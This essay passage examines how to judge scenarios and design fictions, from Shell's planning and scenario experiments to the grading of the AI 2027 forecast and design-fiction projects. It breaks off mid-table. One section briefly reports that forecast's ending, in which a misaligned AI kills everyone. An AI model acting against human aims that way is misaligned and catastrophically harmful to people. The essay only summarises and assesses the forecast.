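People who take part in the same exercise don't necessarily learn the same thing, either. In 2006, Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt described a government-sponsored exercise they had observed as ethnographers. By Lempert's account, the participants split into three groups that interpreted the scenario axes in contradictory ways, and each group published its own report. The same could happen in the drought district. If the group labelled an axis "public to private", one person might take it to mean who owns the water company, another who pays for new pipes, and another who decides which homes lose supply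 first. They could all agree that the axis was important without realizing that they meant different things by it.

This also makes participants' reports weak evidence. Wilkinson and Kupers cite René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz's survey of 77 large companies, which found that formal foresight work helped firms notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. People in van 't Klooster and van Asselt's three groups might have reported the same benefits.

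### What experiments have found

Experimenters can test the effect of scenarios by giving similar people the same problem, letting only some of them use scenarios, and comparing their judgments. Nobody can make the same comparison for Shell in 1973, because there is no way to observe what the company would have done without scenarios.

Paul Schoemaker tested how working with scenarios affects overconfidence in experiments published in 1993. A 90% confidence range has a low and a high figure that should contain the true answer between them nine times out of ten, but most people give ranges that are too narrow and are right much less often. Schoemaker found that MBA students generally gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

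Wider ranges are probably an improvement for overconfident people, but width alone does not prove it. A manager who estimated the district's demand in 2041 at between zero and a trillion litres would be right, but the estimate would be useless. A stricter test would check how many ranges contained the true figures once those were known.

In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions. People with this bias choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. They might approve a drought plan that keeps 80 out of 100 villages supplied with water, but reject the same plan when told it leaves 20 without water. The students were not running a real company, so Meissner and Wulf could not judge the quality of their decisions by how they turned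 out.

In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experts, instead of students, to judge long-range investments in freight transport before and after using scenarios. The experts tended to think better of an investment after a scenario in which it would be useful, and worse after one in which it would not. After several scenarios, they tended to favour more flexible investments. Chermack and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scenario planning helps leaders make more flexible strategies. But it also suggests that the writer of a single scenario can sway experts for or against an investment.

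The fisheries experiment by Gong and colleagues is the most direct comparison between scenarios and forecasts. Participants had to balance several goals under great uncertainty. All of them used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options. The tool presented the future as scenarios to some participants and as forecasts to others.

The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. The main reason seems to be that they gave more weight to the worst cases when choosing.

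Whether that is an improvement depends on the fishery. A robust strategy might mean catching fewer fish in ordinary years to avoid a collapse in a terrible one. This is wise if a collapse would be permanent, but less so if terrible years are very rare and the stock soon recovers. The researchers included Lempert and Andrew Parker, who had long worked on methods for finding robust plans, so they measured success by a standard they already favoured. Even so, they recorded what people chose, which is stronger evidence than Parker's earlier findings about which scenarios people preferred.

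In 2023 James Derbyshire, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues argued for more experiments in foresight research, using scenario planning as their example. In a case study, a company that commissions scenarios may already have unusually curious managers, and an observer cannot tell how much of what follows is due to their curiosity. Randomly assigning participants to groups removes this problem. In 2025 Derbyshire, Dhami and others ran an experiment on teaching risk assessors to expect surprises. That year, Elson Galang and colleagues also studied participatory scenario planning for environmental decisions. Chermack and colleagues report that participants came to see more factors as important, thought more about how they were connected, and trusted one another more.

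These studies measure judgment over a short period and do not show whether anyone's decisions turned out better. To find out, a researcher might persuade 100 water companies to take part, give scenarios to a random half, and count shortages and costs for 15 years. Luck would still make the results hard to interpret, because a company that sensibly prepared for a drought would seem wasteful if the drought never came.

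### What a short experiment would miss

Some decision-makers also take years to change their minds. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Steven González and Loizos Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center became an "integrator" that linked NASA with companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the center in its traditional role.

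Anyone who surveyed those leaders the next day would have recorded a failure. Yet discussion of the integrator idea began at the retreat and continued afterwards, and the center later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. González and Heracleous credit the scenarios with planting the idea. González had spent more than three decades at NASA, which gave the study unusual access but also makes it partly an insider's account. The Shell problem also applies here, because private companies did start flying people into space, and that alone might have changed the leaders' minds.

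### When a persuasive scenario is wrong

A false story can change a decision-maker's picture of the world as thoroughly as a true one, so changing that picture is not enough to make a scenario good. Suppose a consultant tells the water company a gripping but false story in which desalination becomes almost free by 2035. The manager believes it, cancels the pipe repairs and starts to see the whole business differently. Several studies have found that merely imagining a future makes people think it more likely.

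Shell's history contains a possible example. In one of its 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jefferson connects the purchase to the scenario work, and Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, recalled that the work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981. Some people at Shell had seen in 1971 that nuclear plants would take a long time to build and raise safety problems.

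This is one of the clearest cases of an early Shell scenario changing what the company did, and the company lost money as a result. The loss does not prove that the scenario was bad, since it was one of four and its authors had not offered it as a prediction.

The techniques planners use to persuade people don't depend on the message being true either. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where Wack and Ted Newland, another senior planner, decided to frustrate Shell's executives for four or five days until tension reached breaking point. Wack believed the executives would then accept the logic of the scenarios. Turnbull compares this to the methods of cults. Newland later described the job as trying to "manipulate people into being open-minded".

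Planners may also benefit from what their audience comes to believe. Andersson sees the Shell scenarios as tools of influence, intended for governments and the public as well as managers. In Andersson's reading, they repeatedly contrast a harmonious world of free markets with a declining one under state control. Shell would have benefited from ministers accepting that contrast, whether or not it was accurate.

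One defence is that scenarios should loosen beliefs instead of replacing them. When colleagues praised the foresight of Shell's team, one member told them that the planners were "personal trainers", not forecasters. Shell discarded its stories once people grew attached to them, which fits this aim. Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts who used several scenarios became more flexible.

This answers part of the objection, because someone who keeps several futures in mind is less likely to be taken in by one of them. But Wack wanted scenarios to do more than loosen beliefs. The 1973 scenarios presented the disruption as certain and labelled the alternatives phantoms, and Wack called building a new model "the most important job". Loosening a belief does not always improve it, either. The drought district's manager would gain nothing by doubting that the pipes will leak more every year,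 because they certainly will.

A better answer is to apply Wack's first condition, a sound analysis of reality, as strictly as the second. The new picture must be more accurate than the old one, and someone other than the persuader must be able to check it. The argument about the three miracles largely passes this test, because in 1972 a sceptical manager could look up Saudi Arabia's population and the size of its reserves, and ask Shell's explorers about the 30%. The desalination story fails it unless the consultant can show where the savings would come from.

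An organisation could test whether a scenario improves managers' beliefs or only changes them. Each manager would write down what the district's water supply depends on before the workshop and again afterwards. An engineer who had not seen the scenario would then mark each difference as a correction or a new mistake. If a manager had changed ten beliefs, of which four were now right and six newly wrong, the scenario would have had a strong effect but done harm. Where a belief concerns the future and no engineer can check it, the manager could name an observation that would change it back. A manager who can't think of one holds the new belief as rigidly as the old one.

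This stricter version of the view also applies to managers who were right all along. They gain something, even without changing their minds, if they test their beliefs against a demanding scenario and keep them for good reasons.

This view leaves open how much decision-makers' thinking should change. A manager who thought the emergency supply could never fail may leave the workshop sure that it will. If the real chance of failure is one in five, both beliefs are wrong, but nobody can point that out without some estimate of how likely the failure is.

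## The view that a good scenario must answer to probability

Suppose a second emergency supply would cost the water company £1 million, and losing the present one in a drought would cost £3 million. Whether a manager buys the second supply depends on how likely they think the present one is to fail. If the chance of failure is one in five, the expected loss is £600,000, so on cost alone the company should not buy it. The manager could not work this out from a story about the supply failing, however sound the causes in it were.

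Forecasters hold that anyone who offers a scenario as a guide to action should say how likely it is, or at least include claims that somebody can score later. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Over many questions, readers can use the scores to tell whose judgment deserves trust. An author who tells stories without dates or numbers can't be scored, so readers have no record to check.

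### Eight likely steps

A story about the drought district might have eight steps: winters turn dry, the council approves new homes, families fill them, a factory follows, pipe repairs fall behind, the reservoir drops below the intake, the company calls on its emergency contract, and the neighbouring company has nothing to sell. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given all the earlier ones. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. Even if every step were 95% likely, the story would have only about a 66% chance.

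Readers seldom do this calculation. They accept each step as it comes, and many people even judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The condition "given the earlier ones" can greatly change the result. Suppose each of eight events has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying those figures gives 0.4%. But if each event after the first is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the correct figure is about 35% (0.5 × 0.95⁷). Critics who multiply standalone probabilities can therefore make a scenario of closely linked events look much less likely than it is.

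The company still can't relax at 17%, because the reservoir could run low even if the factory never comes. If there were five other routes to dry taps, each with an 8% chance, and no two of the six could happen together, the total chance of dry taps would be 57%. Dry taps would then be more likely than not, although each particular story about them would probably be false. One scenario can represent many similar paths, and the manager mostly needs to know their combined probability.

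This defence works only if the author defines the family in advance. Otherwise the author can later call whatever happened "broadly similar" to the story. For example, "A tenth of the district's homes lose water for more than a day before 2041" covers all six routes, and anyone can forecast it and score the forecast.

### Whether to attach a number

The dispute over probabilities has been sharpest in climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. According to Parson, scenario teams would not even say whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of their range than at its ends, or how likely emissions were to fall outside it. They called the scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound". Critics replied that choosing a scenario and calling it sound already involves a judgment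 of probability, which the teams had not disclosed.

In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident by leading them to overlook other ways of reaching the same level of emissions. They preferred to estimate the probability that emissions would fall within a given range, since any single exact path has almost no chance of coming true.

When scenario writers leave out probabilities, users supply their own, as Lempert also noted. In 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated the odds of different amounts of warming by treating the panel's emissions scenarios as equally likely. The drought district shows the problem with equal weighting. Two of the workshop's four futures are dry, so a user who weights them equally puts the chance of drought at 50%. If the group adds another dry future because somebody has a good idea for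 a story, the estimate rises to 60% without any new evidence about rain.

Parson thinks the best reason for stating probabilities is that they let scenario writers include extreme cases. Writers tend to leave out a very unlikely disaster because including it in a small set of scenarios makes it look likely. Sea-level scenarios in the panel's 2007 assessment, for example, excluded the loss of a major ice sheet. If such a case were labeled "about 1%", a coastal planner could consider it without basing every decision on it.

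Many scenario planners would refuse to assign a probability to a scenario. Herman Kahn valued some scenarios because they drew attention to events that were improbable but very important, and a busy reader can use a low probability as an excuse to ignore them. Kahn and Anthony Wiener also built their 1967 book around a "surprise-free" projection, which they could use as a baseline for comparison without believing it, and they remarked that a future without surprises would itself be very surprising.

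Paul Schoemaker objects that people are too overconfident to assign these probabilities well. They draw their ranges too narrowly, so Schoemaker treats scenarios as a way to mark out the limits of what managers should consider. If the same people had to supply probabilities, they might put 90% on the future they already expected. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin compared plausibility and probability as standards for scenarios in 2014, and argued that plausibility is not just a weak form of probability. They also warned that either standard can keep a group within what it finds comfortable, although discomfort might be a better sign that the group is learning something from the scenario.

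These arguments support Lempert's advice to bring in probability late, but they are less convincing once somebody has to choose. A board that votes against a reservoir has acted as though drought were unlikely enough to accept, even if nobody wrote down a probability. An uncertain estimate is still worth including, since a range of 5% to 40% rules out a manager's certainty that drought will or won't come.

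Parson accepts that explicit probabilities are technically intractable for complex stories, and that people who helped write a scenario seldom need them. But published climate scenarios contain numerical ranges to which experts can attach probabilities, and most of their users had no part in writing them. It seems right to expect probabilities from published scenarios like these, but not from scenarios used only by the people who wrote them. A stranger who downloads Dry and Crowded does not know how seriously it was meant by the eight managers who spent a day inventing it.

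People who did not help make a scenario need more than a probability to judge it. Parson asks for a "traceable account" of how each scenario was made, including where its authors had low confidence or disagreed, so that users can revise or reject it. Few teams provide one, perhaps because the work is laborious and the results can be embarrassing. Opponents will also search the account for mistakes, and Parson advises authors not to hide behind equations in response. Scenarios are speculative, as critics say, but people who refuse to use them speculate too, usually by assuming that the future will resemble the present. Authors can make their speculation more disciplined and show how they arrived at it.

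### Turning a story into questions

In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, proposed a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write contrasting scenarios, then break each one into a cluster of short-term questions with clear answers. These questions work like signposts, except that each has a deadline and a probability estimated by skilled forecasters. As the probabilities change, the planners can see which scenario the world is approaching.

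Suppose the drought district's group puts the chance of Dry and Crowded at 20%. It asks whether the council will approve 10,000 homes by 2030, which it expects in 80% of Dry and Crowded futures and 30% of the others. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Chance of approval together with Dry and Crowded: 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%
- Chance of approval together with some other future: 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%
- Chance of Dry and Crowded if the council approves: 16 ÷ (16 + 24) = 40%

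If the council refuses, the chance falls to about 7%. The group's figures also imply a 40% chance of approval. If good forecasters say 70%, the disagreement is useful even years before the vote, because either the forecasters know something the group doesn't or the group's picture of the council is wrong.

The method depends on finding suitable questions. Whether the neighbouring company will be willing to help, for example, is harder to score than the number of housing approvals, but it may matter more. Planners who keep only the questions that are easy to score could closely track the wrong things.

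Skilled forecasters can also make the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress in AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated that progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. A planner who had used superforecasters' numbers to choose between AI scenarios would have favoured the slower ones. Still, Todd could measure this error only because the superforecasters had made numerical predictions.

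### AI 2027, a story written to be scored

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the fullest recent attempt at a scenario that is also a forecast (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). It is a dated story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and during 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the leading developers slow down, and in the other they race ahead until an AI that does not share human aims kills everyone.

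Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one main story, whereas a workshop would have produced several contrasting futures. They found most claims about the future of AI too vague and wanted to be concrete and quantitative, even if that meant showing only one possibility. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the story period by period, then threw it away and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They hoped that working out a complete picture would help them notice connections they had missed, and that specific claims would let everyone see years later who had been right.

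Kokotajlo gives an example of such a connection in the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. In one of the team's war games, players suggested using advanced AI to build lie detectors that worked. The American and Chinese governments could then check compliance with a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. But the president could also use them to test officials' loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a counter-coup. None of the team had been thinking about lie detectors before.

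The interviewer also raised the multiplication argument with Kokotajlo, who agreed that the chance of exactly this story happening was "extremely small". Kokotajlo expected events to resemble the story only broadly, and thought that a tree of many scenarios would correct readers' false certainty. The team held a contest to get more scenarios written, but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

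Readers of *AI 2027* had to search to find out how likely Kokotajlo and colleagues considered its story. The title named the most likely single year, which is different from the median, the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028, 13% to 2029 and 50% to everything later, including never. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median is the end of 2029. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story in a livelier style, wrote at its launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other members of the team expected later dates. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the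 scenario's opening page in November 2025, seven months after publication.

In a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors said that their forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends and were much better grounded than what followed. They thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

### The authors' own marks

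In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For quantities, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 100% would mean exactly on pace. Overall, progress was at about 65%. Some individual results were:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
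| Leading AI company's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The team averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Without that step, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The team's method is reasonable, since the team cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips companies bought, and it also gave the less flattering result.

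One result depended on which version of its forecast the team graded. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Progress on this measure was at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph. But that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the team's model should have given.

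The team judged that most of its qualitative claims were on pace. Coding agents, for example, had become more autonomous, while general-purpose assistants struggled to attract users. But it admitted that one correct passage, about how companies train AI to follow a written set of principles, was "an easy one", because it was already true before publication. A count of correct claims means little without a comparison, such as how many of them a well-informed sceptic would have made in April 2025.

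If reality continued at 65% of the story's pace, an event that the story placed 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65). The advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it placed this advance later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

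Those dates later changed. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the scenario with events again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The rise from 65% does not by itself show that AI progress had sped up, because the project had dropped some of the older predictions, including the one for the coding test on which progress had been so slow. The update also recorded a clear miss. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together under state control in mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of this.

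Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. They calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. On this point the old story was closer to METR's estimate than the newer model with its explicit probabilities. This should make readers cautious about assuming that the version with numbers is more accurate, though one surprise doesn't discredit the model.

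### What other people found

Outsiders' assessments of the story vary with the standards they use. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) listed what it called an "unnerving number of parallels". In the story, an AI trained to write code and browse the web becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In reality, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, and its developers attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was not entirely an outsider, because it had helped write the original timelines forecast. But it had been the most conservative contributor, and even after listing the parallels it moved its date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

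Some of the parallels FutureSearch drew are generous. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge blocked. In both cases, managers or officials treat concern for safety as disloyalty, but the actor, the target and the outcome differ. FutureSearch acknowledged that it had no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came.

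Naam (2026) gave a much harsher assessment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published eleven days after the announcement that AI might be ahead of schedule. Naam compared the story's trajectory with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' actual work. The trajectory implied tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

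The story's trajectory and Naam's findings can both be accurate for the work they cover. The trajectory came from tidy benchmark tasks, while Naam looked at messier work inside companies. METR's estimate concerned the overall speed of research at a third company and relied heavily on evidence Anthropic itself supplied. The benchmarks are better evidence of whether AI will pass a coding test, and Naam's findings are better evidence of when it could run a research project alone.

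*MIT Technology Review* published its own check of the story's predictions on 9 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine found the story largely right about leading companies' revenue, spending on data centres, electricity use, coding and hacking. Its predictions about society were much less accurate. The story had the stock market rising 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people marching against AI in Washington, and neither had happened. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the story, had until recently estimated that real progress was moving at about 70% of the story's pace.

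Newsroom America also reports a probability, which forecasters want for every scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26% chance to a "fast year" of AI development, driven by automated research, by the end of 2027. At that probability, the story's central idea is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. The authors now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The two forecasts don't describe exactly the same event, but they are close enough that evidence from the next year should favour one over the other.

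### Wrong dates and useless truths

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, in 2021, about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict exports of advanced chips to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He predicted that AI would master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that failed to appear. A chip company that read the scenario in 2021 would still have had useful warning that export controls were coming. But if it had scheduled its preparations to finish in early 2024, the controls would have arrived more than a year before it was ready.

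A scenario with wrong dates can be useful, but how useful depends on what the reader does with them. The drought district's manager can ring the neighbouring company today whether the drought comes in 2033 or 2047. But a reservoir that opens in 2040 would be seven years late for the first drought and seven years early for the second. Shell's planners wrote their two phantom scenarios for this kind of problem. A grading such as "65% of the predicted pace" also helps, because readers can lengthen the scenario's timeline to match and see which of their plans still work.

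A scenario can also come true and be useless. If Fewer Baths came true, the water company would still have gained nothing from it. A scenario may also be accurate about something its reader doesn't need to know. A ministry planning to retrain office workers needs to know how AI will affect jobs and wages, and a story that is right about the electricity used by data centres gives it little help. Most of the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen in secret, and readers who can't see whether such an event has occurred can't use it as a warning, even if the prediction was right to the month.

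Successful warnings are also hard to score. If the manager reads about the shared river and finds another source of water, homes keep their water and the scenario looks wrong. The author can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, as in "If the company finds no other source by 2035, there is a 40% chance that homes lose water before 2041." In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a similar condition, and its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. But nobody can score a conditional forecast when its condition fails. If governments slow AI down, the project will never find out whether its dates were right.

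## The view that a good fiction makes people question the future they are offered

On this view, a good fiction makes people question a future that somebody else has offered them or that they had assumed was coming. It can do this without a client, a plan to test or a forecast. The drought district's household water bill from 2041, for example, charges for a second shower and pays people for reporting a neighbour's sprinkler. It gives no odds, so nobody could score it as a forecast, and it doesn't explain how the district came to adopt these rules. Its designer could still call it a success if a reader asked who had decided that neighbours should inform on each other, and whether the district had to end up that way.

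Julian Bleecker objects to the usual picture of the future as a line on a graph that only goes up. In *design fiction helsinki* (2009), he describes designed objects as props and "conversation pieces". The designer doesn't have to supply a whole world, because people are good at imagining the habits and rules around an unfamiliar object. Jensen and Vistisen, in *Strategic Design Fiction*, explain this with the principle of minimal departure, an idea from literary theory that readers assume a fictional world matches their own except where the author tells them otherwise. Someone who reads the water bill assumes that 2041 still has streets, showers and lawns, so the payment to informers stands out.

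Bleecker (2024) advises people to make something ordinary from the future they are imagining. Someone who wonders how AI will change daily life could build a toaster oven from that future, or at least write its quick start guide, instead of writing another report. The writer of the guide has to settle questions that a report can skip, such as what the owner should do if they disagree with the oven's choice of how brown to make the toast.

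### Preferable for whom

In the mid-1990s Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, designers at the Royal College of Art in London, coined the term "critical design" for invented products that challenge assumptions about the role of products in everyday life. Its opposite, which they call affirmative design, reinforces the way things are. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) consider predicting technology "a pointless activity" and want to use possible futures to understand the present and to discuss which futures people want.

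Dunne and Raby adapt a diagram by the futurist Stuart Candy, in which cones of different widths spread out from the present. The narrowest contains probable futures, where most designers work. A wider one contains plausible futures, where Dunne and Raby place Shell's scenario planning. The widest contains possible futures, including any social or political change that science does not rule out. A fourth cone, for preferable futures, overlaps the probable and plausible cones. Dunne and Raby ask what "preferable" means, "for whom, and who decides?" They answer that governments and industry currently decide, and everyone else has a limited say as voters and consumers.

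Dunne and Raby want designers to work with ethicists, economists and other experts to produce futures that the public can argue about, rather than decide on a future themselves. They require their own scenarios to be scientifically possible and to include a path from today, which can be entirely invented. They want the path to help viewers connect the fiction with their own lives, whereas Kahn wanted one to show where somebody could act.

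They also invent products rather than write essays because a fictional product makes people think as citizens and consumers at once. People tend to discuss a new technology as citizens, in general terms of right and wrong, but buy it as consumers, on other impulses, and their purchases decide which technologies become part of daily life. In Bernd Hopfengaertner's *Belief Systems* (2009), a shopper pays a machine and watches hundreds of teapots flash past on a screen until it stops at the one her expression shows she wants. In another scene, a woman studies the muscles of her face so that she can stop machines from detecting her feelings. A viewer who likes the idea of effortless shopping may like it less after seeing the second scene.

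### A furniture catalogue from the near future

In 2015 Bleecker's studio, Near Future Laboratory, helped to make an IKEA catalogue from an imagined near future. Its main partner was the Mobile Life Centre in Stockholm, where academics worked with about ten companies, and people from IKEA, Ericsson and the city of Stockholm took part. Bleecker (2023) gives the length of the project as four weeks. According to Near Future Laboratory's *The Design Fiction workshop*, groups worked out the contents in a single day. They proposed dozens of products, threw most of them out, and described the rest as if they were pitching them for sale. A vague promise of "connected kitchens" was no use, because a catalogue entry needs a name, a price and small print. The results included:

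- Nostalgi, a sofa for 52,399 kronor that records family life. A household with a single subscription does not get shared ownership of the recordings.
- Nyfiken, a bookshelf service that sends books and other items to suit its owner, after analysing the owner's daily activities and purchases. A person delivers them, and drones may cost extra.
- Liv, a shampoo that grows back in the bottle, for 9.99 kronor a month. IKEA sells it only by lifetime subscription.
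- Avkopplad, a bed canopy that keeps out wireless networks so that people can sleep.

The pictures are as cosy as those in a real catalogue. In one, a mother plays with a child while the father wears a virtual-reality headset and the sofa records the scene. In *The IKEA Catalogue*, Brown, Bleecker and colleagues call this technique equivocality, meaning that readers can take the same page as an attractive offer or as a warning. They wanted readers to consider how they would feel if IKEA replaced Google as the keeper of their memories.

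The makers learned mostly about working together. Employees seldom criticise their company in public, but they could discuss an imaginary bookshelf without seeming to comment on a current product. Academics could try out ideas without the proof they would need for a research paper. Brown and colleagues also noticed a risk that designers may censor themselves to avoid conflict and end up repeating their partners' view of the world. Designers making a catalogue with IKEA, for example, were unlikely to ask whether people should buy less furniture.

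Colleagues used the catalogue in their teaching, and some of the partner organisations later ran their own design fiction events. The Design Museum in London exhibited a reprint, and Bleecker, in *IKEA Catalog*, lists it among the studio's most downloaded works. Downloads show that the catalogue was striking. The partners' events are better evidence, because those organisations spent their own time on them, but they only show that people liked the method. Brown and colleagues do not report what readers thought of the sofa, or any change in what IKEA did. They could have asked a few readers whether they noticed the small print and whether it bothered them.

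### Invented results for devices that nobody had built

The design researcher Mark Blythe used written fiction in Digital Originals, a British research project about art in digital form. An artist who paints on a tablet can't easily sell a limited edition, because anyone can copy the file perfectly. The project team visited artists and held workshops with them, and came up with more ideas for devices than it could afford to build. Blythe therefore wrote about a dozen abstracts for papers that did not exist, each reporting an invented study of an imaginary device.

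In *Research Through Design Fiction*, Blythe first analysed 100 real abstracts from the field to get the form right. The abstracts usually set out a problem, describe a device and a study, and end with a discussion. The word "evaluation" appeared only three times in almost 16,000 words.

One of the invented abstracts described a coin-operated projector that displayed art on an empty shop window. Passers-by ignored it until one of the artists filled its memory with photographs of his own genitals. Distressed pedestrians and bus passengers had to pay several pounds to change the picture, and the artists made "a tidy sum" before the installation closed. The artists' collective and the bus stop were real, and so was the risk that artists would choose images the public found shocking. Once Blythe had written the findings, it was clear that building the projector would not answer the project's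 main questions, and nobody built it.

Another abstract described a lamp that displayed changing works of art in people's homes. Some family members enjoyed it, some found it distracting, and a famous art critic called it "simply foul". Design researchers often call a failed device a useful failure. Blythe wrote the bad review in advance, which made the team ask whether this failure would teach anybody anything.

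A colleague in business studies also used the abstracts to compare ways of earning money from digital art, without needing working devices. Another collaborator misunderstood a vague description of a slowly changing "glass-print" and built a working prototype based on Pepper's ghost, an old stage illusion that uses reflections in glass. Blythe had meant something else but found the mistake more useful.

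The evidence for the abstracts is better than the evidence for the catalogue, because Blythe recorded some of what the readers did next. But Blythe also wrote the abstracts, and did not count how many ideas the team dropped because of them. An invented study also cannot show how real people would behave. As part of the same project, the team also built a real app, Repentir, which lets people photograph an oil painting and rub through its earlier stages, back to the blank canvas. The team learned from field studies, not from fiction, that artists, critics and gallery visitors valued it. The abstracts could instead test the researchers' own reasons for building something. There was also a decision for the abstracts to inform, so a fiction of this kind can be tied to a decision, even though it can succeed without one.

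### Different fictions, different tests

In 2019 Jeff Bezos, founder of the space company Blue Origin, showed animations of giant rotating space colonies where the weather would always be perfect. In the film *Elysium*, the rich live in the same kind of colony with miraculous medical care while everyone else stays on Earth in poverty. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum, in *Evaluating Design Fiction* (2020), treat both as design fiction. The animations were meant to win support and the film to entertain and disturb, so anyone who judged both by a single standard would fault at least one for failing at something it was not meant to do.

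Baumer and colleagues argue that the term "design fiction" covers practices from several traditions, which produce different kinds of knowledge. Reviewers apply the standards of their own tradition and reject work for failing to do something its maker never attempted, much like faulting a small interview study for lacking statistical significance. A stricter definition would not help much, because experts disagree about what should count as design fiction. Bruce Sterling, for example, excludes jokes and parodies, while other researchers have deliberately used silly inventions to find new ideas.

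To illustrate the problem, they wrote five reviews of an imaginary paper that presents fictions based on a study of a marginalised group. All five reviewers claim to be experts. One rejects the paper because its authors call their ideas provocative without evidence that they provoked anyone. Another leans towards rejection because the fictions ignore race, gender and class. A third is undecided and wants the authors to build the most practical ideas. A fourth leans towards acceptance because the people studied helped make the fictions, and the last accepts the paper but wishes it said more about what designers should do.

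The table lists the main purposes that Baumer and colleagues distinguish and the test that suits each, with the water bill as an added example.

| Purpose | Test | The water bill passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or speculative design | Do people question and debate what they took for granted? | Readers argue about whether a water company should pay informers |
| Storytelling | Does the story reveal assumptions about a technology and explore its consequences thoroughly? | The designer adds a story that shows what the payments do to one street |
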